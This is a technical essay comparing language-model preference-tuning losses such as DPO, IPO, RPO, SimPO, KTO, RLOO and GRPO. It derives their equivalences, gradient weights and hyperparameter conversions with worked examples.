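The two losses have the same minimum, but the factor changes how $\beta$ affects training. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that in IPO's original form, the gradient with respect to $\delta_\pi$ is $-1/\beta$ when the policy equals the reference, so lowering $\beta$ makes the first gradients larger. In the RPO form, the gradient is $-\beta/2$, the same as in DPO, so lowering $\beta$ makes it smaller. At $\beta=0.01$, the two gradients differ by a factor of 20,000. Adam cancels most of the effect of scaling the whole loss, but not if the training loss also includes a term with its own fixed weight, such as the SFT loss that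 NVIDIA added.

IPO's target also differs between papers. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) puts $\beta$ inside the square and sets the target to one half, as in RPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) sets it to 1. Fisch and colleagues derive IPO from their own loss by giving the preferred response a reward of 1, so the reward gap is also 1 if the other response gets zero. Doubling $\beta$ when switching from a target of one half to a target of 1 reconciles the versions. A developer who instead copies $\beta=0.1$ unchanged raises the target for $\delta_\pi$ from 5 to 10.

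### The rewards behind the constant targets

An ordinary reward function cannot produce a constant target. Suppose raters always prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. IPO sets a target reward gap of 1/2 for each pair, but if the A–B and B–C gaps are both 1/2, the A–C gap must be 1. The policy's implicit reward gaps add up in the same way, so no policy can meet all three targets. If the three pairs appear equally often, the squared loss is lowest when the A–B and B–C gaps are 1/3 and the A–C gap is 2/3.

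These are the gaps in the reward that IPO was designed to maximise, which is the average probability of beating a randomly drawn opponent. If the opponent is equally likely to be A, B or C, and a response drawn against itself counts as half a win, A wins 5/6 of the time, B 1/2 and C 1/6. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that, in general, the difference in log-ratios between two responses at IPO's optimum equals the gap in this reward divided by the strength of the KL penalty. The target of one half therefore applies to each training record, and the reward gaps appear only when many records are fitted together.

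DPO's infinite target also applies to one record at a time. If 80% of raters choose $y_1$, their records have a target of $+\infty$ and the others have a target of $-\infty$. But the average loss is smallest at $a=\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$, the gap that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to those votes. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) considers the case where the preference probabilities are known for every pair in a finite set of responses and every response has some chance of being sampled. In that case, DPO has exactly one optimal policy, which generally has no closed form.

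For the same votes, IPO gives a gap of 0.3. In general, if a share $p$ of raters choose $y_1$ and the data contain only this pair, IPO's optimum has an implicit gap of $p-\frac12$ and DPO's has $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. When $p$ rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the IPO gap grows from 0.3 to 0.49, while the DPO gap grows from 1.39 to 4.60.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived IPO from a more general objective, ΨPO, which makes this difference explicit. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes ΨPO as maximising the average of $\Psi(p)$ minus a KL penalty, where $p$ is the probability that a response beats an opponent and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. *SLIME* (2026) notes that $\Psi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ gives RLHF and DPO under the Bradley-Terry model, and that $\Psi(p)=p$ gives IPO. $\Psi$ determines how raters' choices become a reward.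 RPO starts from a given reward, and its distance determines how training fits the policy to that reward.

### Methods that supply a reward

A constant target is too large for some pairs and too small for others. For example, an IPO target of 0.5 is five times an explicit gap of 0.1 but only a tenth of a gap of 5. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), this strengthens the signal from hard pairs and weakens the signal from easy pairs, and the weaker signal is the source of IPO's regularisation.

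Distilled DPO, proposed by Fisch and colleagues, replaces the constant with the actual gap between two reward-model scores. Its loss is twice the squared distance at $\eta=1$, so the match is exact. This holds only for the basic version. A "pessimistic" version, for cases where no single reward model is reliable, uses whichever of several reward models gives the lowest distillation loss and adds a penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. The penalty depends on more than the gap between two responses, so this version is not a pure RPO loss.

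BRAIn (Bayesian reward-conditioned amortised inference) also uses a reward model's scores. It applies a softmax to the two scores and another to the two log-ratios, then minimises the KL divergence between the resulting distributions. With two responses, a softmax is the sigmoid of the difference, so this objective is RPO-bwd. Sun and colleagues prove the match for $\beta=\eta=1$, then let the reward gap go to infinity to obtain DPO. Their proof also holds for other values of $\beta$, which only rescale $a$.

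In Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), $r^*(x,y)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from the policy, so the reward changes whenever the policy does. IPO uses the same kind of reward but draws the competing responses from a fixed distribution. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives IPO's optimum as the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the win probability, which is also the form of RPO's optimum. Because a win probability lies between 0 and 1, the reward gap between two responses can never exceed 1. If DNO used RPO-bwd at $\eta=1$, the target label would never exceed about 73%, even for a response that always wins.

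For SteerLM 2.0, an earlier NVIDIA method that trains a model to produce responses with requested attributes $a$, such as a given level of helpfulness, the table has

$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{P(a\mid y,x)\,P(y\mid x)}{Q'(y\mid x,a)}.$$

Here $P(a\mid y,x)$ is the probability that a response has the attributes, $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the response under a language model, and $Q'$ is another model that takes the attributes as input. If $Q'$ is also the reference model, the denominator cancels in the formula for RPO's optimum at $\eta/\beta=1$, leaving a policy proportional to $P(a\mid y,x)\,P(y\mid x)$. By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of responses that have the requested attributes. The reward therefore leads to a sensible optimum, but the losses match only if SteerLM 2.0 also uses one of RPO's distances. Sun and colleagues do not state in their table whether it does.

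### Why SimPO does not fit

To fit SimPO, Sun and colleagues set its margin $\gamma$ to zero and let $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be proportional to the length of the response. With slope $k$, the implicit reward gap becomes

$$\beta\big[\log\pi(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi(y_2\mid x)\big]-\beta k\big(|y_1|-|y_2|\big),$$

whereas SimPO uses

$$\frac{\beta}{|y_1|}\log\pi(y_1\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_2|}\log\pi(y_2\mid x).$$

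The first expression subtracts a length term, while the second divides by length. For example, one response might have 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, and another 200 tokens, each with probability 0.6. At $\beta=1$, SimPO's reward puts the longer response ahead by 0.18. Subtracting a length term with a slope of about −0.33 gives the same lead. If training then raises the longer response's token probabilities to 0.61, SimPO's lead grows to 0.20, but the lead under subtraction grows to 3.5, because the change adds up over 200 tokens.

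A better slope would not make RPO match SimPO here, because every RPO loss for pairs depends on the policy only through $\log\pi(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi(y_2\mid x)$. Its gradient therefore gives the two log-probabilities equal and opposite weights, whatever the distance, reward or reference model. SimPO's weights are proportional to $1/|y_1|$ and $1/|y_2|$, so in this example the shorter response gets twice the weight. The two gradients can agree only when the responses have the same length.

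If both responses have $n$ tokens, SimPO without its margin is DPO with $\beta/n$ in place of $\beta$ and a reference model that gives both responses the same probability. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5, which at 400 tokens corresponds to between 0.005 and 0.006 in DPO. One converted value works for the whole dataset only if every pair has the same length. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) also assumes a fixed response length when it suggests that its theory of DPO should extend to SimPO.

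Sun and colleagues concede in a footnote that their reference model for SimPO is not a valid probability distribution. Subtracting the reference log-probability resembles SimPO's division by length only if the slope of that log-probability with respect to length is close to a typical log-probability per token, such as −0.5. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $100{,}000^n$ responses of length $n$, so the reference probabilities have a finite sum only if the slope is below −11.5.

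A length term fits the framework if it enters separately for each response and a real reference model remains. R-DPO, one of the baselines of Meng and colleagues, adds $\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|$ to DPO's implicit reward gap. This is exactly DPO with a reference model proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\alpha|y|/\beta}$, which is a valid distribution after rescaling.

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2025) states that maximising a length-normalised reward is equivalent to maximising the reward minus $\alpha|y|$ for a suitable $\alpha$. The two objectives have the same best response if $\alpha$ equals the highest reward per token, but they can rank the other responses differently. For example, take three responses with rewards of 10, 180 and 5 and lengths of 10, 200 and 10. Dividing by length gives 1, 0.9 and 0.5. Subtracting $\alpha|y|$ with $\alpha=1$ gives 0, −20 and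 −5, which reverses the order of the last two. Preference training compares many pairs of responses, so having the same best response does not make the two objectives equivalent for training.

SimPO's margin is a further obstacle. It only shifts the sigmoid, so the loss has no minimum at any finite gap. At a gap of $\gamma$ the derivative is still −0.5, whereas a loss that matched a target of $\gamma$ would have a derivative of zero there. Zhao and colleagues interpret the margin as a reference policy whose length-normalised log-probabilities differ by exactly $\gamma$ between the preferred and rejected response of every pair. This has the same problem as IPO's constant target. If the data rank A above B, B above C, and A above C, the gap between A and C would have to be both $\gamma$ and $2\gamma$.

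Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive a simpler relative of SimPO from an objective that rewards the policy's entropy and has no KL penalty. The optimal policy is then proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, and the partition function again cancels, which leaves

$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

Among a finite set of responses, maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, so this loss is an exact case of RPO-bwd with a uniform reference model. Çağatan and Akgün say that length normalisation and the margin do not follow from the derivation. They describe the normalisation as dividing the temperature $\alpha$ by the length of the response. But if the two responses have different temperatures, the terms $\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log Z(x)$ and $\frac{\alpha}{|y_l|}\log Z(x)$ no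 longer cancel, so the derivation no longer holds. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* concludes that SimPO is not equivalent to any KL-regularised reward objective. This is correct for SimPO as people use it, but not for the simpler loss without length normalisation or a margin.

### Losses that need more than a gap

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single responses that raters have labelled good or bad. As *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes it, the loss compares a response's implicit reward $r_\pi$ with a reference point $z_0$ based on the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Up to constants, it is

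$$-\lambda_D\,\sigma(r_\pi-z_0)\ \text{ for a good response},\qquad -\lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0-r_\pi)\ \text{ for a bad one},$$

where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the two classes.

KTO's loss depends on the level of each implicit reward and on the difference between them. Suppose a good and a bad response have implicit rewards of 1 and −1, and the reference point $z_0$ is 0. Adding 4 to both rewards leaves the gap at 2, so the DPO and RPO losses do not change. KTO's loss rises by 0.42 when both weights are 1, because the bad response is now well above the reference point. RPO is designed not to depend on these levels, since the implicit reward is defined only up to an unknown constant for each prompt.

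An SFT term similarly puts a loss outside the framework, because the term depends only on the probability of the preferred response. The complete losses of ORPO, CPO and SLiC-HF, three other offline methods compared by Meng and colleagues, include such a term, as does the mixture of RPO and SFT that NVIDIA used for Nemotron-4.

PPO differs from RPO in how it assigns credit within a response. RPO uses the total log-probability of a response, so its gradient gives every token the same weight. PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token and can reinforce one part of a response while discouraging another. Sun and colleagues name RPO's uniform weighting as a limitation of their framework. The KL-regularised objective that PPO optimises has the same ideal solution as RPO at $\eta=1$, but the training methods are still not equivalent.

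### Other ways to unify the methods

Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO) applies a convex function $f$ to the implicit reward gap. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) bases its analysis on this family. The logistic function $-\log\sigma(z)$ gives DPO, the square $(z-\frac12)^2$ gives IPO, and the hinge $\max(0,m-z)$, with a fixed margin $m$, gives the preference part of SLiC. GPO and RPO overlap wherever the target is the same for every pair, because both RPO distances are convex in $a$. The hinge belongs only to GPO because it is zero for every gap above the margin, while an RPO distance must be zero at a single target. Distilled DPO needs a different target for each pair, which one fixed $f$ cannot provide.

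Raheja and Pochhi call this family ΨPO, although the original ΨPO transforms preference probabilities rather than implicit reward gaps. They also describe KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO as instances of it. Substituting into their general formula gives DPO, IPO and SLiC, but they write separate losses for KTO, SimPO and ORPO. Their broader classification sorts methods by preference model, regularisation and data source, which helps organise the literature but doesn't prove that any two losses are equal.

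Zhao and colleagues break the methods into seven components: length normalisation, the function applied to the gap, a margin, the reference policy, a scaling factor that depends on the prompt and responses, the sampling of training pairs, and an SFT loss. This scheme covers SimPO, since length normalisation is one of the options. It also connects SimPO to ORPO. When the preferred response has the higher average log-probability, an upper bound on ORPO's preference term is a length-normalised loss without a reference model, in which $\beta$ varies with the rejected response. The bound is tight when the two responses have similar average log-probabilities.

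Like RPO, UNA (2024) fits an implicit reward to an explicit one, and its title lists PPO and KTO among the methods it unifies. Sun and colleagues object that UNA did not separate the effects of different design choices. In *Proximal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put PPO's clipped probability ratio into DPO's reward gap to limit how far the policy moves in each update, and add a second version based on KTO.

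*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad) gives a formal test, an algorithm called Opal. It breaks a loss into scores for individual responses, a weight for each pair, and a "link" function applied to the gap between scores. Opal reduces the loss to a standard form if the weights depend only on the prompt and the link is strictly monotone (always rising or always falling). Otherwise it returns a counterexample. Of 33 methods, 25 reduce to 14 standard forms. DPO, conservative DPO and DNO share one form, SimPO and ORPO share another, and IPO has a third. KTO does not reduce because its weights differ between pairs. RLOO does not reduce either, although Sun and colleagues claim it is a special case of online RPO. PPO is outside the test's scope.

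Gaikwad calls two methods equivalent if they rank responses in the same order, even if their gradients differ. This is a much weaker condition than having equal losses. When all the labels for a pair agree, the best gap is infinite for DPO but 2.20 for conservative DPO at $c=0.9$. Gaikwad's further claim that equivalent methods share a global optimum is therefore wrong for these two.

The test is also inconsistent in how it treats IPO. Gaikwad marks IPO's squared loss as passing the monotonicity condition, but the loss falls until the gap reaches its target and then rises. IPO also uses the same score for each response as DPO and differs only in the link. If a different link is enough to put a method in a separate class, conservative DPO should be separate from DPO too. Otherwise, IPO should be in DPO's class. The verdict on SimPO is better supported, because dividing by length changes the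 score.

### Using an equivalence in practice

An exact match lets a developer run several methods with one program. Code that accepts a distance and a target for each pair can train with conservative DPO, IPO, distilled DPO or BRAIn, and a very large target approximates DPO. This makes comparisons cleaner, because the data loading, optimiser and log-probability calculation stay the same. Hyperparameters still need converting, as IPO's two conventions for $\beta$ show.

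DPO, IPO and distilled DPO all use losses that depend only on the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, so each can let the probabilities of both responses fall. Switching from DPO to IPO or distilled DPO is therefore not guaranteed to prevent this.

Components can interact during training in ways one would not expect from the loss formulas. Zhao and colleagues tested a reference policy that mixes the SFT model with SimPO's constant margin. Averaged over four win rates, it added 0.04 percentage points to DPO alone but 1.59 to length-normalised DPO. The exact figures are uncertain, because they report standard errors of about 0.7 to 1.5 points for individual win rates.

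The objective behind an offline loss can also fail when used for online training. Çağatan and Akgün used the entropy-based objective behind their simplified SimPO loss, with length normalisation, to train Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters online to summarise text. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, all three soon overoptimised the reward model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at much lower rates and never beat its SFT starting point, while training with a KL penalty was stable at $10^{-6}$. They suggest that fixed data and the margin normally keep SimPO stable, but they ran each configuration only once.

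## When is the online version the same as REINFORCE?

The RPO loss does not require stored responses. A developer can draw new ones from the current policy at each step, score them with the reward model and apply the same loss. Sun and colleagues report that one version of this online method is equivalent to RLOO. The algebra supports this claim under certain conditions. It also shows why almost the same update can work on old responses, which the usual derivation of RLOO does not allow.

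### Losses for a group of responses

RLOO compares a whole group of responses, so RPO first needs a loss for more than two. For $K$ responses to a prompt $x$, write the implicit and the scaled explicit reward of each as

$$a_k=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)},\qquad b_k=\eta\,r^*(x,y_k).$$

Penalising the squared difference between $a_k$ and $b_k$ directly would not work, because the reward formula for the optimal policy also contains $\beta\log Z(x)$, which $a_k$ leaves out. For example, if two responses each have probability 0.5 under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0 and $\beta=\eta=1$, matching $a_k$ to $b_k$ would require probabilities of 1.36 and 0.5, which is impossible because they sum to more than 1. A usable loss must therefore stay the same when every $a_k$ shifts by the same constant.

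Sun and colleagues give two losses with this property. RPO-sqloo subtracts from each reward the average of the others, then compares the results:

$$\mathbb{D}^{\text{sqloo}}=\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat a_k-\hat b_k\big)^2,\qquad \hat a_k=a_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}a_j,\qquad \hat b_k=b_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}b_j.$$

Adding $\beta\log Z(x)$ to every $a_k$ raises the average of the others by the same amount, so the term cancels in $\hat a_k$.

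The other loss extends RPO-bwd by turning each set of rewards into probabilities with a softmax:

$$\mathbb{D}^{\text{bwd}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k^b\log\frac{q_k^b}{q_k^a},\qquad q_k^a=\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}},\qquad q_k^b=\frac{e^{b_k}}{\sum_j e^{b_j}}.$$

Here a common constant multiplies the numerator and denominator of $q_k^a$ by the same factor, so $Z(x)$ again cancels. With $K=2$, this is the pairwise RPO-bwd loss.

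RPO-sqloo also reduces to its pairwise form, because it is a sum over pairs. Let $e_k=a_k-b_k$ be the error for response $k$ and $\bar e$ the average error in the group. Each error minus the average of the others equals $\frac{K}{K-1}(e_k-\bar e)$. Expanding the squares also shows that

$$\sum_{i<j}(e_i-e_j)^2=K\sum_k e_k^2-\Big(\sum_k e_k\Big)^2=K\sum_k(e_k-\bar e)^2.$$

Together these give

$$\mathbb{D}^{\text{sqloo}}=\frac12\left(\frac{K}{K-1}\right)^2\sum_k(e_k-\bar e)^2=\frac{K}{2(K-1)^2}\sum_{i<j}(e_i-e_j)^2.$$

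The difference $e_i-e_j$ is how far the implicit gap between two responses is from its target. RPO-sqloo is therefore the squared loss summed over all pairs, times a constant. With two responses the constant is 1, while the pairwise loss uses ½, so the loss is twice as large but has the same minimum. With four responses there are six pairs and the constant is 2/9.

*Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, gives a loss with the same sum over pairs, with $\eta=1$ and the constant $1/(K-1)$. Cohere used it on both stored and fresh responses.

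### From the loss to RLOO

The parameters $\theta$ affect either loss only through the implicit rewards, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}S_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x),\qquad S_k=\frac{\partial\mathbb{D}}{\partial a_k}.$$

Gradient descent subtracts this sum, so a negative weight $S_k$ raises the probability of response $k$ and a positive weight lowers it. The weights add up to zero because adding the same constant to every $a_k$ leaves the loss unchanged.

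For RPO-sqloo, differentiating the middle expression of the all-pairs identity gives

$$S_k=\left(\frac{K}{K-1}\right)^2(e_k-\bar e)=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(e_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}e_j\right).$$

At $\eta=1$, the error is $e_k=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r^*$, which is the KL-penalised reward $R(x,y_k)$ from RLOO with its sign reversed. The expression in the last bracket is therefore $-A_k$, where $A_k$ is the leave-one-out advantage. Substituting it gives

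$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{sqloo}}=-\frac{\beta K^2}{K-1}\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)\right].$$

The square bracket contains the RLOO estimator, so descending the RPO-sqloo loss moves the parameters in the same direction as ascending the RLOO objective. The positive factor in front of the bracket is $4\beta$ for two responses and $5.3\beta$ for four. Adam largely cancels this factor, but a developer who uses plain gradient descent or clips gradients at a fixed size has to adjust for it. Gaikwad's formal test could not reduce RLOO to a standard form, but the RPO-sqloo and RLOO gradients agree term by term.

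The derivation treats the sampled responses as fixed. In online training, the parameters affect the expected loss in two ways: they change the probabilities of the responses in the batch, and they change which responses the policy is likely to sample. Sun and colleagues' algorithm differentiates only through the first. Including the second would add a term that discourages the policy from sampling groups of responses with a high loss, and the result would no longer be RLOO. On average, online RPO-sqloo therefore performs gradient ascent on the KL-regularised reward objective rather than gradient descent on its own expected loss. Sun and colleagues write in an appendix that online RPO does not train the policy with reinforcement learning, but for RPO-sqloo the two differ only in how they are presented.

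The responses must also come from the current policy, since otherwise the bracket is not an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. Taking several optimiser steps on one batch breaks this condition, because the policy changes after the first step. The effect may be small in practice. PPO clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities when it is too far from 1, and Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping occurred less than 5% of the time on average in their fine-tuning runs. Removing it made no meaningful difference.

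The last condition is that $\eta=1$, or that $\beta$ is changed to match. For any other value of $\eta$, the method is RLOO with updates $\eta$ times as large and, as in the pairwise case, a penalty of strength $\beta/\eta$.

RPO-sqloo matches the form of RLOO that includes the KL penalty in the reward. According to Lambert, GRPO-style training usually adds the penalty as a separate loss term instead, and many recipes for reasoning models drop it. With $\beta=0$, RLOO still works on the raw rewards, but the RPO-sqloo gradient is zero because $\beta$ multiplies the whole sum. Dividing the loss by $\beta$ before letting $\beta$ approach zero solves this, because the gradient then approaches that of unpenalised RLOO, up to a constant factor.

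### Four responses to one prompt

RPO-bwd's gradient weights are $S_k=q_k^a-q_k^b$, each response's current softmax share minus its target share. These generally differ from RLOO's weights. Suppose a group has rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the policy still equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is 0 and every current share is 25%. The table uses $\eta=1$ except in the last column.

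| Reward | RLOO advantage | RPO-sqloo weight | RPO-bwd target share | RPO-bwd weight | RPO-bwd weight, $\eta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.00 | −2.67 | 64.4% | −0.39 | −0.75 |
| 1 | +0.67 | −0.89 | 23.7% | +0.01 | +0.25 |
| 0 | −0.67 | +0.89 | 8.7% | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| −1 | −2.00 | +2.67 | 3.2% | +0.22 | +0.25 |

The second-best response has an above-average reward, so RLOO raises its probability. RPO-bwd instead lowers it slightly because the response's target share is below 25%.

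RPO-bwd's choice has some justification. Suppose these four were the only possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and $\beta=1$. The target shares would then be the optimal policy's probabilities, and the second-best response would be slightly less likely than under the reference model. RLOO's first step raises its probability, so later steps have to lower it again. In general, the optimal policy raises a response above its reference probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$ (1.05 in this example), which is usually higher than the average reward (0.5 here). At other values of $\beta$, the target shares differ from the optimal probabilities, because the softmax uses $e^{\eta r^*}$ and the optimum uses $e^{\eta r^*/\beta}$.

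The softmax loss also differs from a sum of pairwise losses. Summing the pairwise RPO-bwd loss over all six pairs would give the second-best response a weight of −0.38, and training would raise its probability because it ranks above two of the other three.

A large $\eta$ makes RPO-bwd and RPO-sqloo differ more. At $\eta=10$ the best response has a target share of 99.995%, and RPO-bwd pushes the other three down equally, regardless of their rewards. For RPO-sqloo, the same change only multiplies the first weights by ten. Sun and colleagues tuned $\eta$ between 10 and 30 for online RPO-bwd. Even if the four rewards were only 0.2 apart, RPO-bwd at $\eta=10$ would give weights of −0.61, +0.13, +0.23 and +0.25.

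As with pairs, the two losses have the same ideal solution but approach it differently, and they gave different results in Sun and colleagues' online experiments.

### Softmax and GRPO's standard deviation

Sun and colleagues compare the softmax to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Both limit the influence of extreme rewards. If the best response in the example had a reward of 20 instead of 2, its RPO-sqloo weight would change from −2.67 to −26.7. Its RPO-bwd weight would only reach −0.75, and its GRPO advantage would rise from 1.34 to 1.73.

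GRPO and RPO-bwd behave differently when rewards are close together. Dividing all four original rewards by ten leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged at 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so a group of near ties causes as large an update as a group with clear differences. The RPO-bwd weights shrink to about −0.04, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.04. These weights are nearly proportional to RLOO's, because $S_k\approx(e_k-\bar e)/K$ for small errors. RPO-bwd resembles RLOO when the rewards are close, and it resembles training on only the best response when they are far apart.

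According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), GRPO's advantages differ from RLOO's only by a constant factor and the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When each answer is either right or wrong, the update is the average gradient of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones, multiplied by a weight. Bay and Yearick prove that in GRPO this weight equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

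The same calculation works for the other methods. The table shows how strong the contrast is at the start of training, with eight responses per prompt. Each method has its own scale, so values are best compared within a column.

| Correct responses | RLOO | GRPO | RPO-bwd, $\eta=1$ | RPO-bwd, $\eta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 0.155 | 0.875 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.286 | 0.500 | 0.231 | 0.500 |
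| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 0.075 | 0.125 |

RLOO and GRPO give equal weight to a prompt with one correct answer and a prompt with seven. RPO-bwd gives the harder prompt twice the weight of the easier one at $\eta=1$ and seven times the weight at $\eta=10$.

GRPO's division also changes the training objective. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$, which favours prompts with very high or very low success rates. The softmax in RPO-bwd does not change the ideal solution, because the weights are zero exactly when the gaps match.

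If the responses in a group are all correct or all incorrect, GRPO's advantages are all zero. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens for 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. The explicit rewards also cancel in RLOO and RPO. But once the policy has moved away from the reference model, the implicit rewards in such a group generally differ, and the update pulls the responses' relative probabilities back towards those of the reference model.

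### Training on old responses

Generating responses is slow, so developers often want to reuse them. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each response's contribution by $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$, where $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the response. This ratio is a product over tokens, so small differences per token compound and a few responses can dominate the update. For example, if the current policy makes each of 400 tokens 2% more likely than $\mu$ did, the weight is about 2,750, and if it makes each 2% less likely, the weight is 0.0003.

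RPO-sqloo doesn't need these weights. With $\eta=1$, the formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ implies that every response has the same KL-penalised reward under $\pi^*$, namely $\beta\log Z(x)$. In the example of two responses with rewards 1 and 0, both penalised rewards are 0.62. Subtracting the group average therefore leaves zero, whichever model generated the responses. On old samples, the RPO-sqloo gradient is not the gradient of the KL-regularised objective, but it is still zero at the policy that maximises that objective. The same holds for RPO-bwd.

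In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), Cao, Yuan and Xie study updates that weight each response by its reward minus a baseline for the prompt, with or without a KL penalty and importance weights. They prove that $\pi^*$ remains a stationary point on old data only if the update either uses importance weights for whole responses or combines a KL penalty with a baseline equal to $\beta\log Z(x)$ at the optimum. The average penalised reward of responses from $\mu$ is such a baseline. Without the KL penalty, rewards still differ between responses at the optimum, so no single baseline can cancel them all.

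The result relies on text generation being deterministic in the sense that the current context and the chosen token determine the next context. If a model calls a tool that returns random results, the penalised reward is constant only on average, and $\pi^*$ is generally not a stationary point.

Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) had already made the link to RLOO in *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (CoPG), eight months before Sun and colleagues' paper. For a pair of responses, their method maximises

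$$\Delta\,\delta_\pi-\frac{\beta}{2}\delta_\pi^2=-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big(\beta\,\delta_\pi-\Delta\big)^2+\frac{\Delta^2}{2\beta},$$

where $\delta_\pi$ is the difference in log-ratios and $\Delta$ the explicit reward gap. The last term does not depend on the policy, so this is the squared RPO loss at $\eta=1$ with the sign reversed and a different scale. They prove that its gradient is exactly that of RLOO with two fresh responses, and that $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum on old responses too, provided that the reference model and the data give nonzero probability to the same responses.

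A toy problem with three actions, whose rewards are 2.5, 2 and 1, illustrates the role of the baseline. The optimal policy chooses them 71%, 26% and 4% of the time. The training data consist of 10,000 pairs in which the worst action makes up 70% of the first actions and 90% of the second. CoPG reached the optimal policy. An ordinary policy gradient without a baseline made the initial policy worse, because every reward is positive and the worst action appears most often. Using the current policy's expected reward as the baseline helped, but training still settled on the wrong policy.

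The same data show why the KL penalty is necessary. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per action, and training keeps CoPG's baseline but drops the penalty. The average push on the scores is +0.195 for the best action, +0.208 for the second-best and −0.403 for the worst. The second-best action gets a larger push than the best because it appears more often. These pushes never change, so the policy eventually chooses the second-best action almost every time. With the penalty, the push on an action weakens as its probability grows, and training stops at the right balance.

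### Methods with a moving reference model

An even earlier method, *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024), trains in rounds. Each round, it draws pairs of responses and fits the squared loss to their reward gaps, using the policy from the start of the round as the reference model. At the first gradient step of each round, all log-ratios are zero, so the update is RLOO with two responses and no KL penalty. The penalty begins to take effect as the policy moves away from its starting point.

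Gao and colleagues noted the similarity to RLOO. They also showed that solving a linear approximation of the regression problem gives a leave-one-out gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the policy's output probabilities are to each parameter. They credit this adjustment for REBEL's better results. In summarising Reddit posts, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with REBEL beat human-written summaries 78.1% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. The figures for RLOO were 74.2% with two responses per prompt and 77.9% with four. This comparison can't establish that the adjustment caused the improvement, because the RLOO figures come from Ahmadian and colleagues' paper rather than a matched run, and REBEL was trained with an ordinary optimiser, without computing the Fisher matrix.

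Replacing the reference model every round also changes the policy that training leads to. If each round reached its exact optimum, the policy after $T$ rounds would be proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{T r^*(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Ten rounds would have the same effect as one round with $\beta$ divided by ten.

Group Variance Policy Optimization (*GVPO*; Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to groups, subtracting the full group average instead of the leave-one-out average. At $\eta=1$ with the same reference model, the RPO-sqloo loss is exactly $(K/(K-1))^2$ times the GVPO loss, or about 1.78 times for $K=4$ responses. GVPO also resets the reference model to the latest policy before each batch.

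*GVPO* proves that its method has a unique optimal policy for any sampling distribution that gives nonzero probability to every response the reference model could write. It also infers that training will avoid poor local minima and converge to this policy. That does not follow, because a loss can have one global minimum and still trap an optimiser elsewhere. The extended version, *GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), says only that uniqueness gives training a well-defined target. It also applies the loss to distillation of a teacher model into a student. The two models can use different tokenisers because the loss uses the probabilities of whole responses.

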